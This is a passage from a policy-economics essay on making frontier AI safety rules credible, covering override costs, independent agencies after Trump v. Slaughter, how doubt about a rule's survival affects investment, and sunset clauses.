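An escape clause works only if the cost of an override is more than *b*². Otherwise the government overrides the rule even in ordinary times, and society bears the cost of the override as well as the bad policy. When *b* is 2 and the cost of an override is 2, the escape clause is worse than having no rule. Lawmakers who are unsure how strong the pressure will be should therefore set the cost of an override higher than their best guess suggests.

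In Lohmann's model, the government never uses the override, because the banker concedes just enough to avoid it. Suppose an agency wants to keep the safety duty as strict as it can. When θ is 4, it would relax the duty by about 3.6, since the government would then gain slightly less than 2 by overriding. The average loss falls to about 0.02. The agency relaxes the duty because the government can override it, though an outsider who saw that the override had never been used might conclude that the power was useless.

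### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out companies, and so leaves out decisions about whether to build a laboratory or buy a safety system. Kydland and Prescott were mainly concerned with such decisions, and *b*² is at best a rough stand-in for the investment that doubt prevents. The model also assumes that lawmakers choose the fixed rule without the pressure that officials face later. If companies help to write the rule, it may start out too lenient, and committing to it would lock in the mistake.

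Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, let the government wait and commit later instead of choosing only once. In their example, a central bank decides each year whether to bind itself permanently to zero inflation. If it had to choose between following the rule forever and having discretion forever, it would always choose the rule. Since it can commit next year instead, it prefers to keep its discretion about 30 percent of the time. When Haubrich and Ritter made economic shocks 10 percent more variable, that share rose to about 35 percent. This is the option value of delay, applied to a government's own promises. The same option value makes a government that already has a rule slower to abandon it.

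The model also does not explain where the penalty for an override comes from. A government that can create a rule can usually abolish it, so something has to deter it from doing so. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that the penalty comes from an audience that notices when a government breaks its commitment and punishes it. Voters can remove a government, but they notice only simple events, such as the dismissal of a central banker, and rarely listen to excuses. Specialists are too few to swing an election, but they can tell a justified exception from a broken promise. Germany's central bank, for example, regularly missed its target for the money supply, explained why to the economists and bankers who followed it, and kept its reputation.

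The audience for a frontier AI rule is mostly specialists, such as auditors, researchers and rival companies. They could probably judge whether an exemption from a safety test was reasonable, but it is much less clear whether they could make a government regret granting an unreasonable one.

### Delegating to an independent body

A government can leave the rule open to change but hand the decision to people who feel less pressure, usually an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms and can be removed only for misconduct or neglect. In the model, this reduces *b* while still letting *x* follow θ. Unlike a rigid statute, the agency's rule could therefore change often while companies still trust the reasons for the changes.

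Europe had few independent regulators in the early 1980s and many by the end of the century. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, Gilardi (2005) found that governments created these agencies partly to reassure investors when they opened up and privatized utilities. Governments also wanted to protect their policies from the next government, though an independent agency can preserve bad policies as well as good ones.

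One objection is that a government can take back power it has delegated. Piga describes a 1997 model by the economist Henrik Jensen in which a government can renegotiate its arrangement with the central bank after people have formed their expectations. Delegation then does not remove the temptation to break the promise. How much it helps depends on how hard it is to renegotiate, just as it depends on how hard it is to use an override.

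An agency's formal independence can also be a misleading sign of its credibility. In *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, Trillas and Montoya studied telecoms regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that measures based only on the law were partly distorted. The combination of independence in law and in practice increased the share of people with telephone service. An agency's statute is therefore weak evidence of its credibility until its leaders have defied a government and kept their jobs.

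### *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years Congress could create agencies of this kind because a 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, allowed it to protect the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from being fired without cause. The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of these grounds, and Slaughter sued.

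On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), voting six to three to overrule what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss those who exercise it. The FTC exercises that power by issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies, and an AI regulator would need much the same powers.

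The ruling directly covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. If Congress set up a federal AI commission with power over companies, it almost certainly could not protect the commission's leaders from dismissal.

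The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Its governors kept their protection by five votes to four (DLA Piper, 2026), and the Court relied on the central bank's distinct history. But *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let a governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. The Court posted both decisions online at once. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Roberts threads the needle on executive power* (2026), attributes this to concern about how financial markets would react to half an hour of doubt. No AI regulator has an audience that reacts as fast as financial markets, or the history that the Court relied on.

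The protection that the ruling removed was never complete. Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that presidents often choose an agency's chair and influence its budget, and that the FTC's priorities shifted with each recent administration. But she also argued that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Fixed terms mean little if the president can cut them short, and a president can get around a requirement for members from both parties by firing everyone from the opposing party.

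Roberts argued that independence had never removed politics, because agencies insulated from the president tend to become more responsive to Congress. The majority also thought that presidential control lets voters know whom to blame. By Lohmann's reasoning, the ruling could make breaking a promise more politically damaging, since a president can no longer blame an independent commission. This might deter a president from a decision as visible as abolishing a safety rule, but it is unlikely to prevent an exemption from one test, which few voters would hear about.

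Congress can still require agencies to follow set procedures, and it can require a commission to have a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote before it acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that these requirements could slow an agency down or stop it altogether. For frontier AI, they would help the promise about returns, because a commission without a quorum cannot impose a new price cap, but they would hurt the other promise, because the commission also could not punish a company for skipping a safety test.

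Congress may have more freedom to make an agency independent if the agency mainly investigates and informs. The Court distinguished executive power from gathering information to help Congress make laws, and said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. An independent office that studied AI accidents and reported to Congress might therefore survive a challenge. It probably could not fine a company for refusing to hand over its test results, because the Court counted carrying out Congress's orders against private parties as executive power.

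The decision applies to the federal president, not to the states, which wrote the binding US rules on frontier AI. California's governor cannot dismiss the attorney general, who is elected and enforces SB 53. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and not independent of it, but national governments cannot dismiss the commissioners who run it.

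## How much does doubt about a rule's survival change what firms do?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory for testing AI models costs a company 100 now and saves it 30 in outside testing fees at the end of each year that a law requiring the tests still stands. Repeal makes the laboratory worthless, and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year. If *s* is the chance that the law survives each year, the laboratory is worth

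30*s* / (1.1 − *s*).

| Chance that the law survives each year | Value of the laboratory | Does the company build? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (certain) | 300 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 190 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 135 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 102 | Barely |
| 0.8 | 80 | No |
| 0.67 | 46 | No |

The company builds only if *s* is above about 0.85. A one in ten chance of repeal each year cuts the laboratory's value by more than half, even though the law would probably last for years.

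The result depends on how much the company could recover after repeal. If it could sell the laboratory for 50, it would build whenever *s* was above 0.75. Doubt therefore matters most for spending on things that have no other use.

Doubt can also come from a single event, such as a vote in Congress. Suppose lawmakers will vote on the law within a year, it has a 0.8 chance of surviving, and everyone expects the result to be final. Building now is worth 0.8 × 300 − 100 = 140. Waiting for the vote and building only if the law survives is worth 0.8 × (300 − 100) / 1.1, or about 145. Building today would be profitable, but the company waits because there is option value in keeping its money until it knows more.

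If the law faces a one in five chance of repeal every year, the company never builds, but if it faces that chance only once, the company will probably build a year late. Stokey's *Wait-and-See Investment Options Under Policy Uncertainty* models the second situation for tax policy. In the model, companies stop investing until the government settles the tax, then carry out the postponed projects, which causes a temporary boom.

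### Fear of reversal as a tax

The economist Dani Rodrik studied this problem in indebted developing countries that reformed their economies in the 1980s. Many had opened up trade or stabilized their currencies, but private investment was still disappointing. In *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (working paper 1989, journal version 1991), Rodrik argued that investors' fear of reversal acted like a tax.

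In Rodrik's model, an investor decides whether to move money into an industry that a reform has made more profitable. Moving in costs ε and moving out again costs θ, both as a share of the money invested. If π is the yearly chance that the government reverses the reform, the investor needs an extra yearly return of

π(ε + θ)

to make up for the risk. If the two costs add up to three quarters of the investment, a 10 percent chance of reversal requires an extra 7.5 percentage points, and a 20 percent chance requires 15. These are large numbers, since Rodrik put reasonable interest rates after inflation at about a third to a half of 7.5 percent. They also assume an investor who doesn't mind risk, and most investors do.

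Repeal risk lowers the return more in the laboratory example, because the company loses the whole laboratory and that year's saving if the rule is repealed. Each percentage point of repeal risk lowers the yearly return by 1.3 percentage points.

A good reform can do harm if it replaces a worse policy that people trusted. Rodrik gives the example of a reform that raises an investor's return by 10 percentage points, a large gain. If investors were sure the old policy would last and think the new one has more than a 13.3 percent chance of collapsing each year, they have less reason to invest than before.

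Rodrik's model assumes that a reform never returns once it has collapsed. But after President Trump revoked President Biden's AI reporting requirements, California and New York passed their own, so a company that had built a reporting team in 2024 could still use it. The model probably overstates how much doubt discourages firms from investing in compliance where several governments might adopt similar rules.

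Doubt can also be self-fulfilling. Rodrik points out that investors who respond to a reform become a lobby for keeping it. Suppose the testing law has a 0.95 chance of surviving each year if most companies have built laboratories, because they don't want their investment wasted, and a 0.8 chance if few have. If companies expect others to build, a laboratory is worth 190 and they build. If they expect others to hold back, a laboratory is worth 80 and nobody builds. Either expectation therefore proves correct under the same law.

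### When doubt speeds investment up

The economists Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf showed in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (1999) that doubt can also make companies invest sooner. They considered a tax credit that the government suddenly switches on and off, as the US government had repeatedly done with its credit for business investment. A company that has the credit today and fears losing it has a reason to invest before it ends.

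Suppose a wind turbine is worth 110 to a company, costs 100 to build this year and will cost 90 next year, and that a tax credit pays 20 of the cost. If the credit is certain to last, the company gains 30 by building now and (110 − 90 + 20) / 1.1, or about 36 when discounted at 10%, by waiting a year, so it waits. If the credit has an even chance of disappearing by next year, waiting is worth only about 27 on average, so the company builds now.

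The turbine and the laboratory differ in when the company needs the policy. The turbine's owner secures the credit by building, so repealing the credit later doesn't hurt the owner. The laboratory pays off only if the law stays in force after construction. Doubt about a policy's survival therefore speeds up spending that locks in a benefit and slows down spending that depends on the policy continuing.

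Brief or random changes in tax can also encourage investment. Brusco and Glass estimate that companies' tax burdens tend to be lighter when their productivity is higher, and that this encourages investment about as much as a 1 percent subsidy. The effect is small, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same pattern in safety rules.

The US production tax credit, which Congress created in 1992, paid wind farms for each unit of electricity they produced in their first ten years. Congress repeatedly let the credit expire and then renewed it, which made it a natural test of how doubt about a rule's survival affects firms.

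| Year | The credit | New wind capacity, in megawatts (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Due to expire on December 31 | 1,700 |
| 2002 | Expired until March, then renewed | 400 |
| 2003 | Due to expire on December 31 | 1,700 |
| 2004 | Expired until October, then renewed | 400 |
| 2005 | Renewed in August, before it expired | 2,400 |
| 2006 | In force all year | 2,500 |
| 2011 | In force all year | 6,800 |
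| 2012 | Due to expire on December 31 | 13,100 |
| 2013 | Renewed on January 2 | 1,100 |

Developers rushed to finish before each deadline, and construction collapsed the year after. In 2005 Congress renewed the credit before it expired, and construction did not collapse.

The 2013 figures are the most revealing because the credit had lapsed for only a day or two. A wind farm takes a year or more to plan, and in 2012 few developers had prepared projects for a year in which they might receive no credit. Many had also already finished projects they would otherwise have built in 2013. The average for 2012 and 2013 was about 7,100 megawatts, close to the 2011 figure, so doubt seems to have changed the timing of construction more than the total. That comparison doesn't show how much developers would have built with a stable credit, and it leaves out what a year with few orders cost turbine factories.

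In *Impact of Public Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* (2010), Merrill Jones Barradale attributes much of the slump to contract negotiations. A developer and an electricity company cannot easily agree on a price when neither knows whether the credit will exist, so they put off signing. An AI developer and an auditor could also put off signing if they don't know what the audit will have to cover.

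### Measuring doubt with newspapers

Economists cannot observe what every company expects its government to do, so many of them use newspapers as a substitute. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built the best-known index. For each month since 1985, they counted the articles in ten large US newspapers that contained at least one word from each of three groups:

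- "economic" or "economy"
- "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- a policy word such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House"

They divided each count by the newspaper's total number of articles, then averaged the newspapers and set the long-run mean at 100.

Counting words is a crude way to measure policy uncertainty, so students also read 12,000 articles and judged whether each one really discussed it. The index based on their judgments had a quarterly correlation of 0.86 with the computer's version. Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers also gave similar results. The index barely moved during the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, which produced thousands of articles, so it does not simply follow political drama.

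Baker and colleagues then compared companies by how much of their revenue came from the federal government, because they expected doubt about policy to matter more to a missile maker than to a restaurant chain. The index rose by 135 percent between 2006 and 2012. For a company that sold a quarter of its output to the government, the estimates imply that a rise of this size would lower the investment rate once, by 0.68 percentage points, or about a sixth of the rate at a typical company. It would lower employment growth by 4.6 points. The effect on sales was small enough to be chance, and the theory predicts a weak effect there because companies that are waiting to invest can still sell what they already make.

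These results are mostly about government purchases, so they are an imperfect guide to safety rules. Baker and colleagues also built separate indexes for particular kinds of policy. When doubt about financial regulation rose, financial companies' share prices became much more volatile, but the implied fall in their investment was modest.

Across the whole economy, investment fell by about 6 percent and employment by 0.35 percent after a rise in the index like the one before 2011–2012. Baker and colleagues warn that the rise may not have caused these falls, because governments change policy in response to a weak economy. When they added a survey of consumer confidence to the calculation, the largest effect on industrial production shrank by about a third.

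Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion used a version of the same index to study 10,278 US companies from 1987 to 2013. They estimated that doubling policy uncertainty lowers investment rates by about 8.7 percent on average, according to Szudejko's *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* (2016). Rising uncertainty might explain roughly a third of the 32 percent fall in investment between 2007 and 2009. The effect was larger for companies whose investments were harder to undo and for those that relied on government spending. It grew for four or five quarters and lasted up to eight, after which companies made up for some of the delay, as Gulen explains in Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017).

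This fits the wait-and-see story well, but the index has a serious problem. In a bad economy, companies invest less and newspapers write more about what the government might do, so the index and investment would be linked even if doubt had no effect.

Akey, Julio and Liu (2023), in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, tested whether economic conditions explain the link between policy uncertainty and investment. They used past figures such as employment, prices and output to split each of twelve text-based uncertainty indexes into a predictable part and an unpredictable part. Past conditions explained more than half of the movement in most of the indexes. Only the predictable part was associated with lower investment. The unpredictable part, which still included shocks such as the September 11 attacks and the 2011 debt-ceiling fight, had no effect in most of their tests. They also found that bad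 economic news predicted more uncertainty later, but more uncertainty did not predict a worse economy.

Akey and colleagues do not conclude that doubt is harmless. The predictable part may contain real doubt that nobody can separate from the bad economy. But their result is a good reason not to use the 8.7 percent figure as an estimate of the effect of doubt alone.

Elections are a better test because their dates don't depend on the economy. Candace Jens, a finance professor at Tulane University, studied about 8,200 US companies from 1984 to 2008. Companies cut their capital spending by an average of 5 percent before an election for governor in their home state, and by up to 15 percent if the race was close, according to Tulane's Freeman School of Business. Her estimate doesn't rely on counting words, and the larger cuts before close races are consistent with doubt being the cause. But an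 election puts many policies in doubt at once, so the figures don't show how firms would respond to doubt about a single rule.

Doubt can also weaken a government's attempts to encourage investment. *Investment Responses to Tax Policy Under Uncertainty* (Guceri and Albinowski, 2019) compares two very similar subsidies that one country introduced two years apart, the first in a stable period and the second in a very uncertain one. Companies exposed to the uncertainty put off investing despite the generous subsidy, while sheltered companies still responded strongly. The uncertainty was about the economy in general, but the same reasoning applies to a government that rewards safety research while companies doubt the rules around it.

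### Tariffs that might have risen

Before 2001 the United States could easily have withdrawn the low tariffs it charged on Chinese goods. Congress voted every year in the 1990s on whether to do so, and the House of Representatives passed the bill three times, though it never became law. In 2000 the average tariff on these goods was 4 percent, and withdrawing the low rates would have raised it to 31 percent. The threat ended when China joined the World Trade Organization and received permanent low tariffs.

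Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, used this change to measure the effect of doubt alone, since the tariffs exporters paid hardly changed. They compared products that had been at risk of a large tariff increase with products that had been at risk of a small one. Exports grew faster where the threatened increase was larger, and Handley and Limão estimate that ending the threat accounted for about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005.

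Two checks make the result more convincing. As the theory predicts, the effect appeared only in industries where starting to export requires spending that a company cannot recover. It also remained after controlling for changes in US demand and in China's exports to other countries.

Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, dispute the timing. The United States first gave China low tariffs in 1980, and the products that faced the greatest threat of a tariff increase in the 1990s were mostly those whose tariffs had fallen furthest in 1980. Exports of these products may have grown quickly because companies were still responding to the 1980 cut. Alessandria and colleagues followed trade from 1974 and found that most of the catching up happened before China joined the WTO.

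They still found that doubt had a large effect, but that it came earlier. In their model, exporters in the early 1980s behaved as if the chance of losing the low tariffs was more than 70 percent a year. That chance fell to about 10 percent in the mid-1990s and 5 percent by 2001. Without this doubt, exports would have completed about 90 percent of their adjustment by 1985, rather than only a third.

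Alessandria and colleagues estimated these probabilities by fitting their model to the trade figures, so the estimates do not directly measure what exporters believed. Chinese subsidies for exports to the United States could have produced the same pattern, though the researchers know of no direct evidence of such subsidies.

If the estimates are roughly right, the low tariffs became much more credible while remaining easy to revoke. The company in the first example would not build its laboratory at a 70 percent yearly risk of repeal but would at 10 percent. Exporters took about a decade to change their minds, which is a long time for rules on frontier AI.

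### States that had changed their minds before

Investors may also judge a new rule by how a government treated an old one. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 US states passed laws to open their electricity markets to competition, and eight had repealed them by 2007. Many states also began to require electricity companies to buy a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, found that companies took these requirements less seriously and built less new renewable capacity in states that had reversed the earlier reform.

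Fabrizio's study is the closest match to the laboratory example, because a renewable power plant lasts for decades and loses much of its value if a state drops the requirement. But the states that repealed their reforms may have differed from the others in other ways. California, for instance, had suffered blackouts and the bankruptcy of its largest electricity company, and those events alone could have deterred investors.

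### AI investment during the policy reversals

If doubt about rules reduces investment, we would expect AI companies to have invested cautiously since 2023. The Trump administration has revoked President Biden's executive order, withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on advanced chip exports before companies had to comply, and changed its policy on licenses to sell chips to China. Congress has still not settled whether to preempt state AI laws.

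Yet Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and about $400 billion in 2025. Some of this paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

This is at most weak evidence against the theory, because nobody knows what the companies would have spent under stable rules. It does show that doubt about AI policy doesn't stop AI investment in general. Several explanations are plausible, but all are inferred from the theory or from other industries, and none has yet been tested the way Handley and Limão tested the tariff threat.

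Chips earn money mostly from customers and lose their value within a few years. Suppose a company can buy chips for 100 that will earn 50 at the end of each of the next four years, and that those earnings are worth 158 today. If there is a one in three chance each year of a new rule that permanently cuts the earnings by a fifth, the chips are still worth about 140, and the company buys them. The same yearly chance of repeal makes the laboratory worth 46, and the company does not build it. High expected returns can therefore explain why companies kept buying chips, but they are not evidence that compliance spending was equally safe.

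Waiting is valuable only if the opportunity is still there later. In the example of the single vote, waiting was worth 145 and building at once 140. If a year's delay reduced the later benefits by more than 2.5 percent, for instance because a rival took some of the customers, building at once would be better. The finance professor Steven Grenadier showed in 2002 that competition can remove most of the value of waiting.

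A race between companies fits what they say about AI, and it would explain why they hurried despite doubting that the rule would survive. But a race gives a company little reason to hurry with a compliance laboratory, since customers rarely choose a model because its developer was the first to prepare for a law. The race may even take money away from compliance.

Most of the federal reversals removed burdens or left companies freer to sell, so a company could be less sure about next year's rules and still expect them to cost less. Doubt about federal AI rules came mixed with good news for developers, whereas the newspaper indexes mix doubt with bad news because they rise when the economy is bad. State laws added burdens, but California's and New York's cost the largest companies very little compared with their spending on chips.

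*Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment* finds that policy uncertainty does not seem to affect investment by the largest companies, about 20 percent of those listed on the stock market. The companies that build the most data centers are among the largest in the world, so they can pay lawyers to follow every bill and can absorb the loss if they guess wrong. Smaller developers may have reacted differently without changing total investment much.

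Doubt about whether rules would last may have changed what companies bought and where they built without changing how much they invested overall. Companies have a reason to build data centers in the United States instead of abroad if an export rule might return, and to use consultants and short contracts to meet a state law's deadlines if Congress might override it.

Some evidence suggests that expected rules change how companies divide their spending on AI. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), US managers who read about possible AI regulation intended to use AI in fewer parts of their business and to spend more on planning their AI strategy, partly at the expense of training staff. But the experiment recorded intentions, not spending, and the managers worked at companies that use AI, not at those that develop frontier models. The experiment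 also varied whether managers expected rules, not how long they thought the rules would last.

A better test would follow Handley and Limão in comparing companies that face different risks. For example, researchers could compare safety hiring at companies just above and just below the revenue threshold in New York's RAISE Act, before and after Congress debated a federal law that would override the act. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, too few for reliable statistics.

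Auditors and testing companies may be easier to study because there could be more of them and their business depends on the rules, which puts them in nearly the same position as the company with the laboratory. If doubt has a large effect anywhere in AI, it should affect how many of these firms open, how many permanent staff they hire and how long their contracts last.

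## Do expiry dates make lawmakers learn, or bring the lobbyists back?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A company deciding whether to build a testing laboratory therefore knows years in advance when the law might disappear. Supporters hope the deadline will make lawmakers look at the evidence, while critics think it mostly gives lobbyists a reason to come back.

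### What happens if nobody votes

If Congress does nothing, a permanent law continues and a law with a sunset clause ends. This difference matters a lot because Congress finds it much easier to do nothing than to act, and a single committee chair can often block a new statute. That makes a permanent law hard to repeal and a temporary one hard to renew.

The first Congress argued about expiry dates in 1789. Elbridge Gerry warned that if a law taxing imports had no expiry date, the president or a single house could block its repeal, and James Madison's proposal to add a date won (Gersen, *Temporary Legislation*, 2007).

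A duty to review a rule is much weaker than an expiry date, because the rule continues whatever the review finds. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* reports that nine federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text in 90 percent of their reviews. Reviews can evidently work, but how well depends on who runs the agencies.

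The invented two-period rule from earlier shows when expiry is better than permanence. It costs 10 a period and has a one in three chance of averting harm of 30 a period. Because it also prevents lasting damage, it is worth 5 even if nobody can repeal it. If Congress repeals a useless permanent rule with probability *r* and renews a needed temporary rule with probability *q*, the permanent rule is worth 5 + 6.67*r* and the temporary one 5 + 6.67*q*. The temporary rule is therefore better if Congress is more likely to renew a needed rule than to repeal a useless one.

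The two mistakes cause equal losses here only because the rule breaks even on average in each period. If it averted 60 instead of 30, failing to renew it would cause two and a half times the loss of failing to repeal it. A sunset clause would then do better than a rule that Congress never repeals only if Congress renewed needed rules more than 60 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that Congress never renews a useless rule. Critics of sunset clauses doubt exactly that.

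### The case for an expiry date

Gersen's main argument is that lawmakers know more at the second vote than at the first, which helps most when the first decision was likely to be wrong. Congress also often legislates just after a disaster, and people tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid or recent. A temporary law lets Congress respond without committing itself permanently while people are still frightened. Gersen accepts that people may instead have worried too little before the disaster.

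A third argument for expiry dates is that they give lobbyists a reason to be honest. Lobbyists often know more than lawmakers and have reasons to hide what they know, but one who will need the same lawmakers' votes in three years has a stronger reason to be honest now. This matters for frontier AI because companies hold much of the evidence. But the tax law scholar Rebecca Kysar, answering Gersen in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), objects that frequent contact can also lead lawmakers to serve the lobby instead of the public. Both effects are plausible, and neither Gersen nor Kysar measures which is larger.

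An expiry date can also make compromise easier, because opponents who lose the first vote know they will get another. Frazier warns that this can be a trick. Supporters may promise their opponents a faithful review, and then the political mood changes and the temporary law becomes permanent.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás recommends temporary laws, particularly for new technologies, and pairs them with experimental laws, which apply to a limited group or place for a limited time and end with an evaluation. Ranchordás answers the objection that temporary laws undermine legal certainty by arguing that people can plan more easily for an end date they have known from the start than for a sudden repeal.

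However, companies' behavior under a temporary law can mislead the lawmakers who study it. Gersen points out that a costly duty can look useless because companies expect it to end and do little to comply, while a temporary benefit can look more effective than it is because companies rush to claim it. Lawmakers could then mistakenly drop the duty and keep the benefit.

Kysar adds that lawmakers can correct a permanent law without a deadline. In 1993 Congress wrote into law a ban on visits by foreigners with HIV, and in 2008 it removed the ban because scientists agreed that such visits posed no health risk. The example is weak support for permanent laws, though, because the correction took 15 years.

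### Paying for a law, and paying to be left alone

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what a person or company could earn in a competitive market. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it can provide rents, for example through licenses that keep newcomers out of a trade. Companies organize to get such a rule because a few of them each gain a lot, while customers do not organize against it because the loss is spread across millions of them. This is called rent-seeking, which means spending effort to gain from government favor instead of from production.

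In 1987 the law professor Fred McChesney argued that officials can also take the initiative by threatening a harmful rule, or withholding a helpful one, until somebody pays. This is called rent extraction. One of his examples is a Federal Trade Commission rule that would have made used-car dealers tell buyers about known defects. Congress had told the commission to write a rule for dealers, then vetoed the result in 1982. The dealers' association gave money to nearly nine in ten of the members who supported the veto and ran for reelection that year. The members received campaign money, but neither the dealers nor the public gained much from the episode.

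It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company bought a favor or lawmakers extracted a payment by threatening to take a benefit away, because both end with a contribution and a favorable vote. Rent extraction needs a believable threat, and the threat to repeal a permanent law is weak because repeal is difficult. An expiry date makes the threat believable, because the company loses its benefit unless lawmakers act. Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax provisions therefore bring the same lobbyists back at every renewal.

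Lawmakers may not gain from repeated renewals, because companies should pay less for a shorter benefit. Suppose a tax break saves a company 10 a year starting now, interest is 10 percent, and the company will spend up to a tenth of a tax break's value to get it. A permanent break is worth 110, so the company spends up to 11. A two-year break is worth about 19, so the company spends up to 1.9. If it does so at every renewal, the total, discounted to today, is again 11.

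But US law limits how much a company's political committee can give a candidate per election. If the limit is 2, the permanent break brings in 2 and the series of renewals still brings in 11. The limit does not apply to everything companies spend on politics, so the real difference is probably smaller.

### The research credit and its companions

In 1981 Congress created a tax credit for companies that increased their spending on research, and set it to expire at the end of 1985. It then renewed the credit more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

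Congress did learn something about the research tax credit. At first, the credit depended on how far a company's research spending exceeded its average over the previous three years. Spending more in one year raised that average for the next three, which removed much of the incentive to spend more. Economists pointed this out, and Congress changed the formula in 1989.

Congress learned less later. The credit's new formula compared most established companies with their own research spending in the mid-1980s. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found the formula out of date and suggested dropping it. Congress kept the formula each time it renewed the credit, and again when it made the credit permanent. In December 2014, with less than two weeks of the year left, it renewed the credit for 2014, which could hardly encourage research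 that companies had already done.

Other tax breaks have an equally mixed record. Gersen notes that Congress extended a credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But Congress let a tax exemption for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992.

*Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014) reports that by 2014 more than fifty tax breaks had been neither made permanent nor repealed. Viswanathan's *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* (2007) argues that expiring tax breaks are permanent in practice, and that doubt about their future lets lawmakers extract money from lobbyists. Vice's *On Top of Everything, the GOP Tax Bill Is a Giveaway* reports that one member of Congress collected 120 checks, worth more than $230,000, from political committees with a stake in whether their tax breaks would continue. This fits Viswanathan's argument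 but doesn't prove it, because companies also give money to lawmakers who have no renewal coming up. A better test would compare donations from research-heavy companies before and after 2015, when their tax credit became permanent.

Lawmakers have also chosen many of these dates for reasons unrelated to learning. Kysar gives the example of a Congress that has agreed to lose no more than $10 billion in revenue over ten years. It can pass a permanent tax cut of $1 billion a year, or one of $2 billion a year that expires after five years but that everyone expects it to renew. Lawmakers who choose the second option for this reason are not planning a review. This accounting trick matters less for safety rules, which cost the government little.

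Safety rules also differ from tax breaks in who wants them renewed. A tax break has a few beneficiaries who will pay to keep it. A safety duty protects the public, but the companies that would lobby hardest are the ones it burdens. The tax record suggests that lobbying leads lawmakers to renew useless benefits, and the same pressure makes them more likely to let a useful safety duty expire.

### Sunset reviews in the states

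In 1976 Colorado passed one of the first broad sunset laws, which put expiry dates on state regulatory agencies. By the early 1980s about three dozen states had copied the idea. Enthusiasm faded quickly. Gersen reports that reviews placed heavy burdens on agencies and legislative committees, and that people saw few benefits. Guido Calabresi, a judge and legal scholar, wrote in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway.

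*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a recent Archbridge Institute study by Ryan Quandt, is much more positive. It summarizes research by Quandt and Tanner Jones on about 60 years of state data, which found that adopting a sunset law was associated with a 27 percent rise in economic output per person within ten years. That is too large to believe as an effect of reviewing agencies, many of them small licensing boards. The estimate also shrank considerably when Quandt and Jones excluded states without a good match for comparison. A more plausible finding is that the gains tapered off after about five years. Quandt suggests that the first reviews eliminated weak agencies and the rest then learned how to survive.

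State legislatures also use these reviews to gain power. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that a legislature can use to reduce the governor's influence over state boards.

Texas has run the best-known system of expiry dates since 1977. Most state agencies there expire about every twelve years unless the legislature continues them. Before each expiry date, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own professional staff, studies the agency, holds hearings and recommends changes. The legislature has abolished roughly ninety agencies, but it moved the work of more than half of them to other agencies. It has also adopted most of the commission's recommendations, and these changes to surviving agencies probably matter more than the abolitions.

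Even in Texas, a good review does not guarantee a smooth renewal. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used the approaching expiry of the board that licenses doctors to press for a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the board, and the bathroom bill failed. Two years later the legislature ended its session without renewing the board that licenses plumbers, and the governor kept the board running with emergency powers still in force after a hurricane.

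### The Patriot Act

Six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a fierce debate and a short extension, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date.

One of those two was section 215, which let investigators obtain business records. The National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Many members did not know this when Congress renewed the section in 2011, so the vote could not have been a real review of the program.

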